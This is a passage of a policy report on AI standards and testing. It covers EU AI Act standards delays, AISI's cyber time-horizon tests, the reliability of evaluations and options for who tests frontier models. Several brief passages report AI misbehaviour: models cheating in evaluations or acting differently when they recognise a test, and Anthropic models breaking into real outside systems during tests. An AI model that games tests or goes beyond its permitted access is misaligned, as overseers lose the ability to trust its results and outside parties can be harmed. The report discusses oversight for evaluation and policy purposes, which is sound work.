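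Late standards also helped delay parts of the AI Act itself. The Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In July 2026 the EU moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so the people the rules protect will wait up to 16 months longer. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

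In late October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only one of these standards with legal effect. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) shows that in July, drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and terminology were out for public comment, and drafts on bias and data quality were due to follow in September. EN 18286 took almost a year to get from public comment to legal effect. If the drafts on bias and data quality take as long, they will have legal effect around September 2027, leaving companies about three months before the first new deadline.

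None of this work is aimed directly at frontier models. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers of these models to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give a company the legal presumption that comes with following a harmonised standard.

### Industry influence

Companies have good reasons to send people to these committees. They know the technology, will have to apply the standards, and gain if those standards suit products they already sell. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the AI committee. The Commission replied that, in a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

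It is hard to tell who is right, because the Commission has no official figures and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, and the campaigners want them to disclose those clients. A headcount also doesn't measure how much time each person can give. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, which few charities can afford. The Commission accepts that the groups it funds still struggle with the cost and length of the process. ECOS, for example, seems mainly to monitor the AI work, although ANEC has experts in every working group.

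The Commission argues, fairly, that applying its own conflict-of-interest rules to standards committees would exclude the companies that build AI systems. But publishing experts' employers and clients wouldn't exclude anyone. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A government that funds an expert's time could also make disclosure a condition of the grant.

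Moving the drafting into a government agency doesn't remove the problem. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) criticises the American centre for becoming industry's "primary point of contact" and neglecting bias and discrimination. Oduro had asked at a 2023 workshop for every working group to address these harms, and reports that the centre's planned group on society and technology became one on safety and security. The centre's stated aim of American "dominance" in international AI standards could also make other governments more reluctant to adopt its methods.

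### Faster routes

NIST launched its zero drafts pilot project in March 2025 to shorten the drafting stage, and chose AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets as the first two topics. NIST gathers suggestions and public comments before it hands a text over, and people can send them by email without joining a committee. The draft on documentation came out in July 2026, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as the project's first document.

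That was 16 months after the launch, whereas EN 18286 took 29 months to reach public comment. The comparison overstates NIST's advantage, because a standards body still has to take up NIST's draft and run its own process. The pilot has not yet shown that committees will accept a text they didn't write, or that they will spend less time arguing about it.

Britain has already turned a government text into a European standard. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidelines on secure AI development with its American counterpart in November 2023. DSIT used them to write a draft code of practice and consulted on it in 2024. DSIT's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* shows that it planned from the start to take the code to an international standards body. The final code came out on 31 January 2025, and DSIT submitted it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute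 (ETSI).

ETSI completed a technical specification on 15 April, less than three months later. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) found that the specification's 13 principles and five lifecycle phases were identical to those in the British code. After another round of comments, ETSI released a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), an entry in the Estonian standards body's catalogue, lists the standard as valid in Estonia from 31 December and free to download.

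The whole process took about 25 months from the first guidelines, and only 11 from the final code. This is probably the most encouraging case for a budget-holder, since a fairly small government team wrote a text that other countries adopted almost unchanged. But ETSI had an easier job than the AI Act committee. Its standard is about 16 pages long, while the draft of EN 18286 ran to more than 50. The ETSI standard sets baseline security requirements, for which NCSC could draw on existing guidance. Companies also had less reason to fight over the wording, because the standard doesn't give them a presumption that they comply with the AI Act.

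National adoption doesn't show that companies use a standard. EN 304 223 is voluntary and only a year old, and companies have little reason to hurry with EN 18286 before the high-risk rules apply. A count of downloads or sales would help a little, but it would include people who read the document and did nothing. In deciding how to spend the next pound, it matters much more how many organisations changed what they do than how many countries list the standard.

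AISI's Inspect software doesn't go through a committee. A tester who downloads it gets a common way to set tasks, run a model and record the results. AISI can correct a fault as soon as someone finds it, whereas ISO and IEC typically revise their standards every five years. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and its related tools, but gives no numbers. The maintainers of a public collection of tests built for Inspect counted more than 70 in 2025. That count reflects what outsiders have contributed but doesn't show how many laboratories run the tests.

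Two laboratories can both run Inspect and still use different methods. If they give the model different prompts, tools or token limits, their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. AISI also decides what goes into its releases, without a vote by the governments and companies that rely on them. A purchaser who wants to put a test method into a contract would still need to specify the software version and all the settings, which is much of what a written standard would do.

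## Whether standards can be written before the research is done

Standards for test methods depend on research, because a committee has to choose the settings for a test and experiments are needed to find out which settings matter. Some research also depends on standards. In *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), NIST explains that auditors need an agreed practice before they can check a company's practices against it, and that testers have to agree on what to test, and how, before they can settle on shared datasets.

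The two kinds of spending compete mainly for people. Few specialists can both test a frontier model and negotiate wording in a committee, and time they spend on one is unavailable for the other. But a government that has already paid for research can often share it cheaply. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide by the AI institutes of nine countries and the EU. It refers testers to AISI's protocol for drawing out a model's full ability and to a paper by AISI and its American counterpart on reading transcripts.

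### Four conditions for a standard test

A test should meet four conditions before a committee turns it into a standard.

- **Validity:** the test measures what the tester claims it measures, and the result still holds outside the laboratory.
- **Repeatability:** a second competent laboratory that follows the same instructions gets roughly the same result.
- **Stated error:** the report gives a range that probably contains the true value, and makes clear what that value describes.
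- **Useful life:** the test can still tell stronger models from weaker ones when the committee finishes drafting.

Validity, repeatability and stated error matter for any measurement. Keeping a measurement useful over time is harder in AI than in most fields because the systems being measured change so quickly.

### AISI's cyber test as an example

AISI has a set of self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a piece of software. It gives each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need. It then runs a model on all the tasks and estimates the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, called its time horizon. In simplified form, AISI fits a curve

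p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and a and b describe the model. The time horizon is the value of t at which p equals 0.8. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes.

The test is a valid measure of whether a model can solve isolated hacking problems, but that is only part of what a real attacker has to do. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and some tasks that are quick for people are hard for models, while some long ones are easy. Similarly, when NIST analysed the results of 22 models on a set of difficult science questions, it found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related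 to how hard the questions were for the models. A standard based on AISI's test could reasonably cover skill at isolated tasks, but not the ability to break into a well-defended company.

Repeatability depends heavily on how long the model may work. AISI normally stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reported that the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with that limit and about 14 hours with 50 million tokens. Two laboratories using these limits could therefore test the same model carefully and publish results that differed by a factor of seven. Progress over the past year also appeared about 60% faster at 50 million tokens.

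A standard could require 2.5 million tokens. Laboratories' results would then agree, but they would understate what the models can do, probably by a growing margin, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI recommends reporting a curve of results at several token budgets instead. It is also trying to find a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra tokens stop revealing harder tasks that the model can do. Until it succeeds, a standard could require the curve but couldn't specify one correct budget.

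AISI reports the error in its estimates, which it measures by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts. The error is large for the best models because only six tasks take eight hours or more. A model with a true success rate of 60% on such long tasks would still solve all six about one time in twenty (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score doesn't rule out quite an unreliable model. The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. AISI's February 2026 estimate of the doubling time is 4.7 months, and it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

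The useful life of the test is the biggest problem. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the tasks stop being useful, at the latest, when the best model's horizon reaches 12 hours. If the current horizon is h and the doubling time is D, the remaining life is

D × log₂(12 hours / h)

This takes five and a half doublings from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. With AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months per doubling, the tasks would have lasted about 44 months, slightly longer than the 41 months EN 18286 took from request to legal effect. With the February 2026 estimate, they would have lasted 26 months, less time than it took just to draft EN 18286.

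Both figures were far too high. By May 2026, less than eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million token limit. AISI wrote that without the limit, success rates were so high that it couldn't calculate a horizon. A committee that had started writing a standard based on these tasks in autumn 2025 would still be drafting it. The method of timing experts and fitting a curve is much more durable than the tasks, because AISI can apply it to harder ones.

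### How reliable other tests are

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on 16 expert interviews and a review of research, found no agreed terms or methods for evaluating the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. It noted that AI testers lack the well-developed theory that safety testers in aerospace and medicine can rely on. The institute thought evaluations were most useful for exploring risks, less useful for investigating a particular company, and least ready for deciding whether a model could go on sale. This is a problem for anyone who wants a standard for acceptable results, since such a standard would mainly be used to decide what can go on sale.

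Testers have made progress since then, but NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

Results also vary with the set-up in subjects other than hacking. AISI found that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two public software engineering benchmarks by about 25%, but on a healthcare benchmark every model stopped improving within its usual limit. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running its code. A fixed limit may therefore be adequate for some subjects, and a committee could standardise those tests earlier.

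According to the Network, different hosting companies can serve the same model in versions with materially different abilities, and answers vary somewhat even when testers turn off the model's deliberate randomness. The guide therefore asks testers to record the host as well as the model's version and settings.

Many published scores also leave their error unclear. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 publication, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is usually the one that a purchaser or regulator cares about, and it is less certain, because the benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. An approximate 95% margin of error is

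1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of questions answered correctly and n is the number of questions. For a model that solves half of 41 tasks, the number in the benchmark behind the Kimi K3 estimate, the margin is about 15 percentage points either way. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about which model was better without either making a mistake in its arithmetic.

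Tests also quickly become too easy for models. AISI found that in 2023 the best models could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and that by 2025 they were starting to complete tasks that typically need ten years or more. Keeping the questions secret helps with a related problem, that developers may have trained a model on the answers, but it can't stop models from becoming good enough to answer everything. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with image analysis.

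Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that the cheating it found can make a test result unusable.

### What the measurement network has agreed

The network behind the July 2026 guide began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In an early joint exercise, members tested two open-weight models with prompts in ten languages, which gave them some practice at running comparable tests. In December 2025, the network took its present name, made the UK its coordinator and narrowed its focus to the science of measurement.

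By February 2026 the members agreed on several basic principles. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists, among others, setting a clear objective before testing, reporting enough detail for others to repeat the work, stating uncertainty, and considering different languages and cultures. The guide gives more specific advice. For example, it advises against adjusting prompts on the questions used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest unseen until the end. When one AI model marks another's answers, it recommends comparing a sample of the marks with human judgements.

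The Network takes a sensible middle position on repeatability. It says testers should always score different models in the same way, but don't always have to give them the same instructions. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, and a test of what each model can do at its best has to allow for that. Two laboratories may therefore choose different prompts, so they have to keep full records of what they tried.

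The guide appeared 20 months after the network was founded, and it covers only automated tests with existing question sets, which are the easier part of the subject. It leaves out red teaming, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it doesn't explain how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, although many of its practices apply to those tests. AISI's most important cyber tests are tests of agents.

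The members haven't settled how flexible a report template should be, how much testers should publish, or how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes have since published papers on some of the open questions, and the network plans to give particular attention to agents next. It is encouraging that ten members with different laws and interests agreed on a text. But agreement on good practice doesn't establish that their laboratories would now get the same results, and a joint test of one model under the new guide would be a better check.

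### Research first or standards now

People who want research to come first worry that an early standard would lock in a poor test. NIST warns that a standard written ahead of the science could be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". It could also be hard to remove, because companies would build their procedures around it, laws and contracts might refer to it, and the committee might not revise it for five years. If a 2025 standard had required AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, a developer in 2026 could have truthfully certified a horizon of 2 hours for a model that could manage 14 hours with a larger token budget. The American computer security criteria of the 1980s are a precedent, since the government wrote them with stand-alone machines in mind just as networks were spreading.

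A standard can leave out the parts that go out of date. It can require testers to report results at several budgets, state their error and keep some questions unseen, while a separate body replaces the tasks as models master them. This works well for test methods but not for limits on acceptable results, because a limit needs a number, and that number is meaningful only for a particular set of tasks.

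People who want standards now point out that laboratories keep testing in the meantime. Each gets used to its own method, and its old results become harder to compare with those of other laboratories. NIST reports that the people it consulted repeatedly asked for faster AI standards, partly to prevent governance frameworks from fragmenting. Late standards can also delay legal protections, as they did under the AI Act.

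Their better argument is that many useful standards don't need a mature test. A committee doesn't need to know how to measure hacking ability to decide what a developer should disclose about a model, what access an outside tester should get, or how quickly a company should report an accident. NIST considers process standards especially important while good measurements are missing. Companies have also developed similar practices without waiting for better tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies on severe risks.

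However, those policies still depend on tests. When METR first compared them in 2024, every policy it studied relied on capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. If a test underestimates a model's abilities, the company won't apply the safeguards. A process standard might make this worse if customers take a certificate as evidence that the model itself is safe.

The case for writing standards now seems stronger for standards on processes, while the case for doing the research first seems stronger for standards that set limits. Delaying process standards has drawbacks, and better tests wouldn't change most of their text. The two sides disagree less about test methods than it may appear, since a government can publish guidance and change it every year.

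NIST seems to have chosen caution. Its planned starting text for a standard on AI testing will set out a general framework and "will not focus on specific TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). Another draft describes how organisations can build their own evaluations rather than rely on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Neither is likely to go out of date quickly, but two companies could follow the same document and still produce scores that nobody can compare.

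### A rule for sorting subjects

NIST's 2024 plan sorted subjects into those ready for standards, those needing more scientific work and those needing substantial groundwork. It put test methods in the "ready" group, but added that some, including red teaming, might need more research. A budget-holder should therefore judge whether each proposal is ready, rather than each broad subject.

If a proposal doesn't depend on a test score, and organisations already have workable practices to draw on, it is ready for a standard. If it does depend on a test, that test should meet all four conditions. A test that is valid for a narrow purpose, but whose settings or questions are still changing, is suitable for provisional guidance. The guidance should have a version number and a review date, and it shouldn't be legally binding. If testers can't yet show that a score measures what they intend, the money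 should go only to research.

| Proposal | Main reason | What to fund now |
|---|---|---|
| What developers should publish about models and datasets | Needs no test score, and developers already use similar documents | Standard |
| How companies should plan for and report incidents | Cybersecurity offers practices to borrow | Standard |
| How to run automated question-and-answer tests | Institutes agree on the basics, but models soon master the questions | Provisional guidance |
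| How to test agents on long hacking tasks | Reporting several budgets is already useful, but nobody knows the right minimum | Provisional guidance, with further research |
| What hacking score makes a model too dangerous to release | Nobody can yet link scores to success against defended companies | Research |

Some proposals will move up the table. When provisional guidance comes up for review, the government could pay two laboratories that had no part in writing it to test the same model separately. If their results agree within the stated error, and the questions seem likely to still matter when drafting is finished, the guidance is probably ready for a committee. If the results differ, the laboratories' records should help reviewers find the setting that the guidance failed to specify.

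## Who does the testing if government only sets the standard

Warner's plan works only if someone other than the government tests the models. The tester could be the developer, an assessor the developer hires, a single body the industry pays for, or one of several licensed private regulators competing for the developer's business. Each arrangement moves most of the cost of routine testing from taxpayers to companies, but the government still pays part of it.

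| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | What government still funds | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing | Developer | Developer | Published methods, disclosure rules, repeat tests on a sample of models | Developer misses its own mistakes or plays them down |
| Accredited assessors | Developer | Developer, from an approved list | Accreditation and checks on the assessors | Assessors go easy on clients to keep them |
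| Industry-funded body | Developers jointly | Nobody, since one body tests every frontier model | Oversight of the body and secret national security work | Body becomes lenient, or the largest companies shape its rules |
| Licensed private regulators | Developer | Developer, which can switch | Setting goals, licensing and auditing the regulators | Regulators help clients to cheat, or have too few clients to compete |

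### Developers that test themselves

Developers can test their own models more cheaply and quickly than anyone else because they already have full access, but they can miss things. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, which led the company to disclose three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside reviewer, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Staff found the fourth incident because they had to gather records for METR, before METR had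 reviewed anything.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's 186-page report on its own risks, highlights another lapse. The company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests.

Anthropic published both mistakes, and outsiders would probably have struggled to find them otherwise. A less candid company could follow the same government standard, make the same mistakes and report nothing. So a government that relies on self-testing needs rules on what developers must disclose, and enough testers of its own to repeat some of the tests.

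### Assessors that developers hire

Accreditation is official recognition that a laboratory or auditor is competent to check products against a standard. Governments already use it for security products, which private laboratories test under the Common Criteria. The US government also uses it for cloud computing through FedRAMP, in which accredited assessors test a service against federal security standards and write a report. An agency official then decides whether to accept the risk, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which includes a policy memo on frontier AI.

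Outside assessment of frontier models is much less formal, and developers decide who gets access and on what terms. METR's work with Anthropic is a well-documented example. In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of the next report for METR (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They also thought the report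 fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR was getting much deeper access by then. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members had company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

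On 5 November METR published two assessments that drew on extensive private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

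METR knew more than it had in October, but its readers saw less of the evidence. They have to trust METR's judgement unless a government employs someone with the right to read the private version. If officials are going to rely on private assessors, employing a few such people would probably be good value.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough to be a check at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models that would be expensive to buy. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

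Despite these ties, METR's published criticism suggests it doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. But METR had no power to stop a launch, so nobody knows how either side would behave if it had that power. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An accreditation body could make similar criteria binding, extend them to friendships and former jobs, and apply them to every developer's assessors.

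### One body that the industry pays for

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a single American body to test the most capable models. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises US brokerage firms, is funded by them, and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

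The new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and for signs of deception, and it would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US. Less capable models would be exempt. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, though the government would presumably still pay for oversight and for its own laboratories' share of the testing.

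Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first, much faster than a formal standards committee could. But if models must pass the tests, the body would have to set passing scores before anyone could reliably link scores to harm.

The voluntary stage also has critics. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants a clear plan for making reviews compulsory and independent audits of whether companies have met the standards. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would skip the voluntary stage. According to SiliconANGLE, he proposed a framework modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's supervision of aviation about a month before Hassabis made his proposal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day.

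Amodei's proposal specifies who can stop a launch, but the agency would still need someone to run the tests. It could hire its own testers or rely partly on the companies' staff, as the FAA does when it delegates checks to aircraft manufacturers. Either way, it would need funding from taxes or fees before it started using its powers. With too few testers, it would have to delay models for months or approve some it hadn't examined properly.

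Other governments might hope to rely on an American body rather than pay for their own testing. Kahn points out that many countries already follow the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. However, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) expect allies to be reluctant to accept an American body with industry funding as the judge of international standards. They suggest reserving seats for allied governments. They also warn that a body with early access to every company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, so protecting it would be expensive.

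### Private regulators that compete

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, object to letting companies or standards committees decide how much risk the public should bear, because neither answers to voters. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. Each company must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The risk of losing their licence if they miss the government's targets should discourage them from competing by being lenient. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the companies hiring a regulator.

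Hadfield and Clark give the example of red teaming to prevent the misuse of models for biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of frontier models had to hire a licensed red team. A group of experts would decide which teams' work justified high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists make certain toxins, and would refine its criteria with experience. Hadfield and Clark expect paying customers to attract investment in better testing methods, which they think governments are badly placed to develop. AISI's simulated networks and testing software suggest they are a little too pessimistic about government.

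Hadfield and Clark's plan seems better suited to markets with many companies and visible results. A government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and with self-driving cars it could compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients. That comparison wouldn't work for red teams that test for biological risks, because the government can't wait for several attacks to learn which team was careless. Hadfield and Clark also accept that competition will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, since each regulator needs several clients.

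A government could compare red teams by giving them a model with weaknesses it already knew about. Suppose it planted 20 equally difficult weaknesses, and one team finds 90% of such weaknesses on average while another finds 70%. The worse team would still match or beat the better one about one time in 13, so the government would need to plant more weaknesses or repeat the trial. It would also need staff who could plant weaknesses that challenged an expert team, and those staff could do much of the testing themselves.

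### Conflicts of interest

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to many investments that later failed. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest comparison to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

The comparison with rating agencies fits hired assessors better than an industry-wide body. A company that disliked one agency's rating could try another, but a developer would have no alternative to a compulsory national body. Licensed private regulators would give developers that choice. In explaining the ratings failure, Hadfield and Clark instead emphasise that the agencies were legally protected from liability for their mistakes and that no government body formally supervised them. They also blame underfunded government oversight for failures before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. If they are right, paid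 assessors can be trustworthy, but only if someone funds proper supervision.

To limit the industry's influence, FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members. Hassabis also wants most of the board of his proposed watchdog to be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change and the board gradually moves away from public priorities.

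FINRA's record gives some reason to worry. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it isn't neutral. But a former head of enforcement at FINRA has also said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

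This suggests that a public majority on the board isn't enough, but it doesn't establish that a government agency would be stricter or more open. The Commerce Department's leaders held back CAISI's results on DeepSeek-R1 for months, even though no AI company funds the department.

Nguyen and colleagues propose funding three jobs separately. Only non-industry money would pay for specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering group such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. RAND, for example, could contribute its knowledge of national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights. Companies would commit money and model access for several years in a single agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

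This would be a big change for standards work, because someone else would have to pay for the experts whom companies now lend. The shared tools might not be neutral, because scores can depend heavily on default settings such as the token limit, which someone has to choose. The people who write the specifications should probably choose those settings too.

Nguyen and colleagues are less clear about who would pay the evaluators. If developers provided most of the money, the evaluators would still have some of the conflict of interest that the plan is meant to remove. But the plan is clear that a government that can afford only one of the three jobs should fund the specifications, which is close to Warner's advice.

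### Separating the standard-setter from the verifier

An executive order of June 2026 gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a role in setting classified benchmarks for models with advanced hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models meet them. In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that nobody outside the process can correct a mistake, so the agency could delay a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Developers can't see the benchmarks or check that the agency treats all developers alike. Since the programme is voluntary, they may decide not to take part.

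An FAS memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. The NSA would still make the final decision, but it would have another organisation's findings to consider. The memo suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, although a firm figure would need a formal estimate.

The research centres don't depend on AI developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would pay them. That would make them less independent of the NSA, whose judgement they were supposed to improve, than of the developers.

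The same objection applies less strongly to AISI and CAISI, which both write and run tests. Forbidding them to do both would be wasteful, since NIST learned some of what is in its benchmark guide by testing models. A less wasteful safeguard would be to have a second laboratory repeat a test before anyone used the result to block a release.

### Whether there are enough assessors

All these plans would compete for a small group of people. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and only some of them work directly on evaluations. Placing six people with each of five developers would take 30. But METR can cover several companies at once, as it did in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The supply of evaluators is also growing, and Anthropic now works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as well.

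Private companies can also build tests for government, though the main recent example was slow. Scale AI announced a partnership with CAISSI in February 2025, and they published their first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, chemistry. Experts wrote 600 questions about knowledge that people could use for good or harm, and Scale tested about 30 models on them. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best model reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

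Scale told FedScoop that it could easily repeat the work in any other subject the government cared about. It has a commercial interest in saying so, and the first benchmark appeared 20 months after the partnership began. Scale also has a tie to a developer, since Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. DualChem gives the government a reusable test with questions that models shouldn't have seen, but it doesn't add many people who can red team a new model or judge a developer's safety claims.

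The law will soon increase demand for qualified auditors. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois in July 2026 became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Accounting and consulting firms could probably learn by then to check whether a company had followed its own procedures. Far fewer people can judge whether a model's risk is low, and METR reports that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret much of the private evidence. Frontier auditors will also have few potential clients, so losing one could cost an auditing firm a large part of its income.

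A government could increase the supply of assessors by letting outside assessors work alongside AISI's staff, which would slow AISI down for a while. It could also pay new assessors to examine a model that AISI had already tested, and accredit those whose findings were good enough. If it cut its own testing before enough assessors were ready, it would mostly rely on developers to test their own models.

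## What happened when governments tested computer products

Four decades ago, the US government faced a choice in computer security much like Warner's. At first its own staff tested commercial products against criteria it had written. It later moved the testing to commercial laboratories, then changed what those laboratories check. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* covers most of this history. He reviewed the criteria before publication and later worked for Microsoft, so he knew the programme from both sides. He concludes that its drawbacks seem to outweigh its benefits.

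### The Orange Book

In the late 1960s, the American armed forces wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer without seeing each other's secrets. Experts advised the Defense Department that existing technology couldn't do this safely. The government funded research and prototypes of secure systems for most of the 1970s, but the Air Force's main project collapsed in 1976 when its funding ran out. By the end of the decade, the department had decided instead to write criteria and evaluate products that companies were already selling against them.

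The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly called the Orange Book, were first proposed in 1979 and published in final form in August 1983. They set out six classes for products that passed. In the lowest two, C1 and C2, users decide who can read their files. From B1 upwards, the system labels each file by its classification and keeps secret information from people without clearance, whatever the file's owner wants. The top class, A1, also required mathematical proofs about the design. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, evaluated products using its own staff and people from federally funded research centres.

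The centre expected companies to reach C2 quickly, add labels for B1, and then build the really secure systems, but most companies stopped early. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. That year Digital Equipment cancelled the last attempt by a major company because there were too few customers. Of the 76 evaluations the centre completed from 1984 to 1998, 60 were at C2 or B1.

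In this case, the people who wrote the standard could draw on more than ten years of research on labelled systems, but they were wrong about who wanted them. Commercial customers had no use for the labels, and a Naval Research Laboratory experiment found that a military email system built on the same principles was almost unusable. A budget-holder who asks whether a test is technically ready should also ask a few likely users whether they would act on the result.

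### Arguments about what the criteria meant

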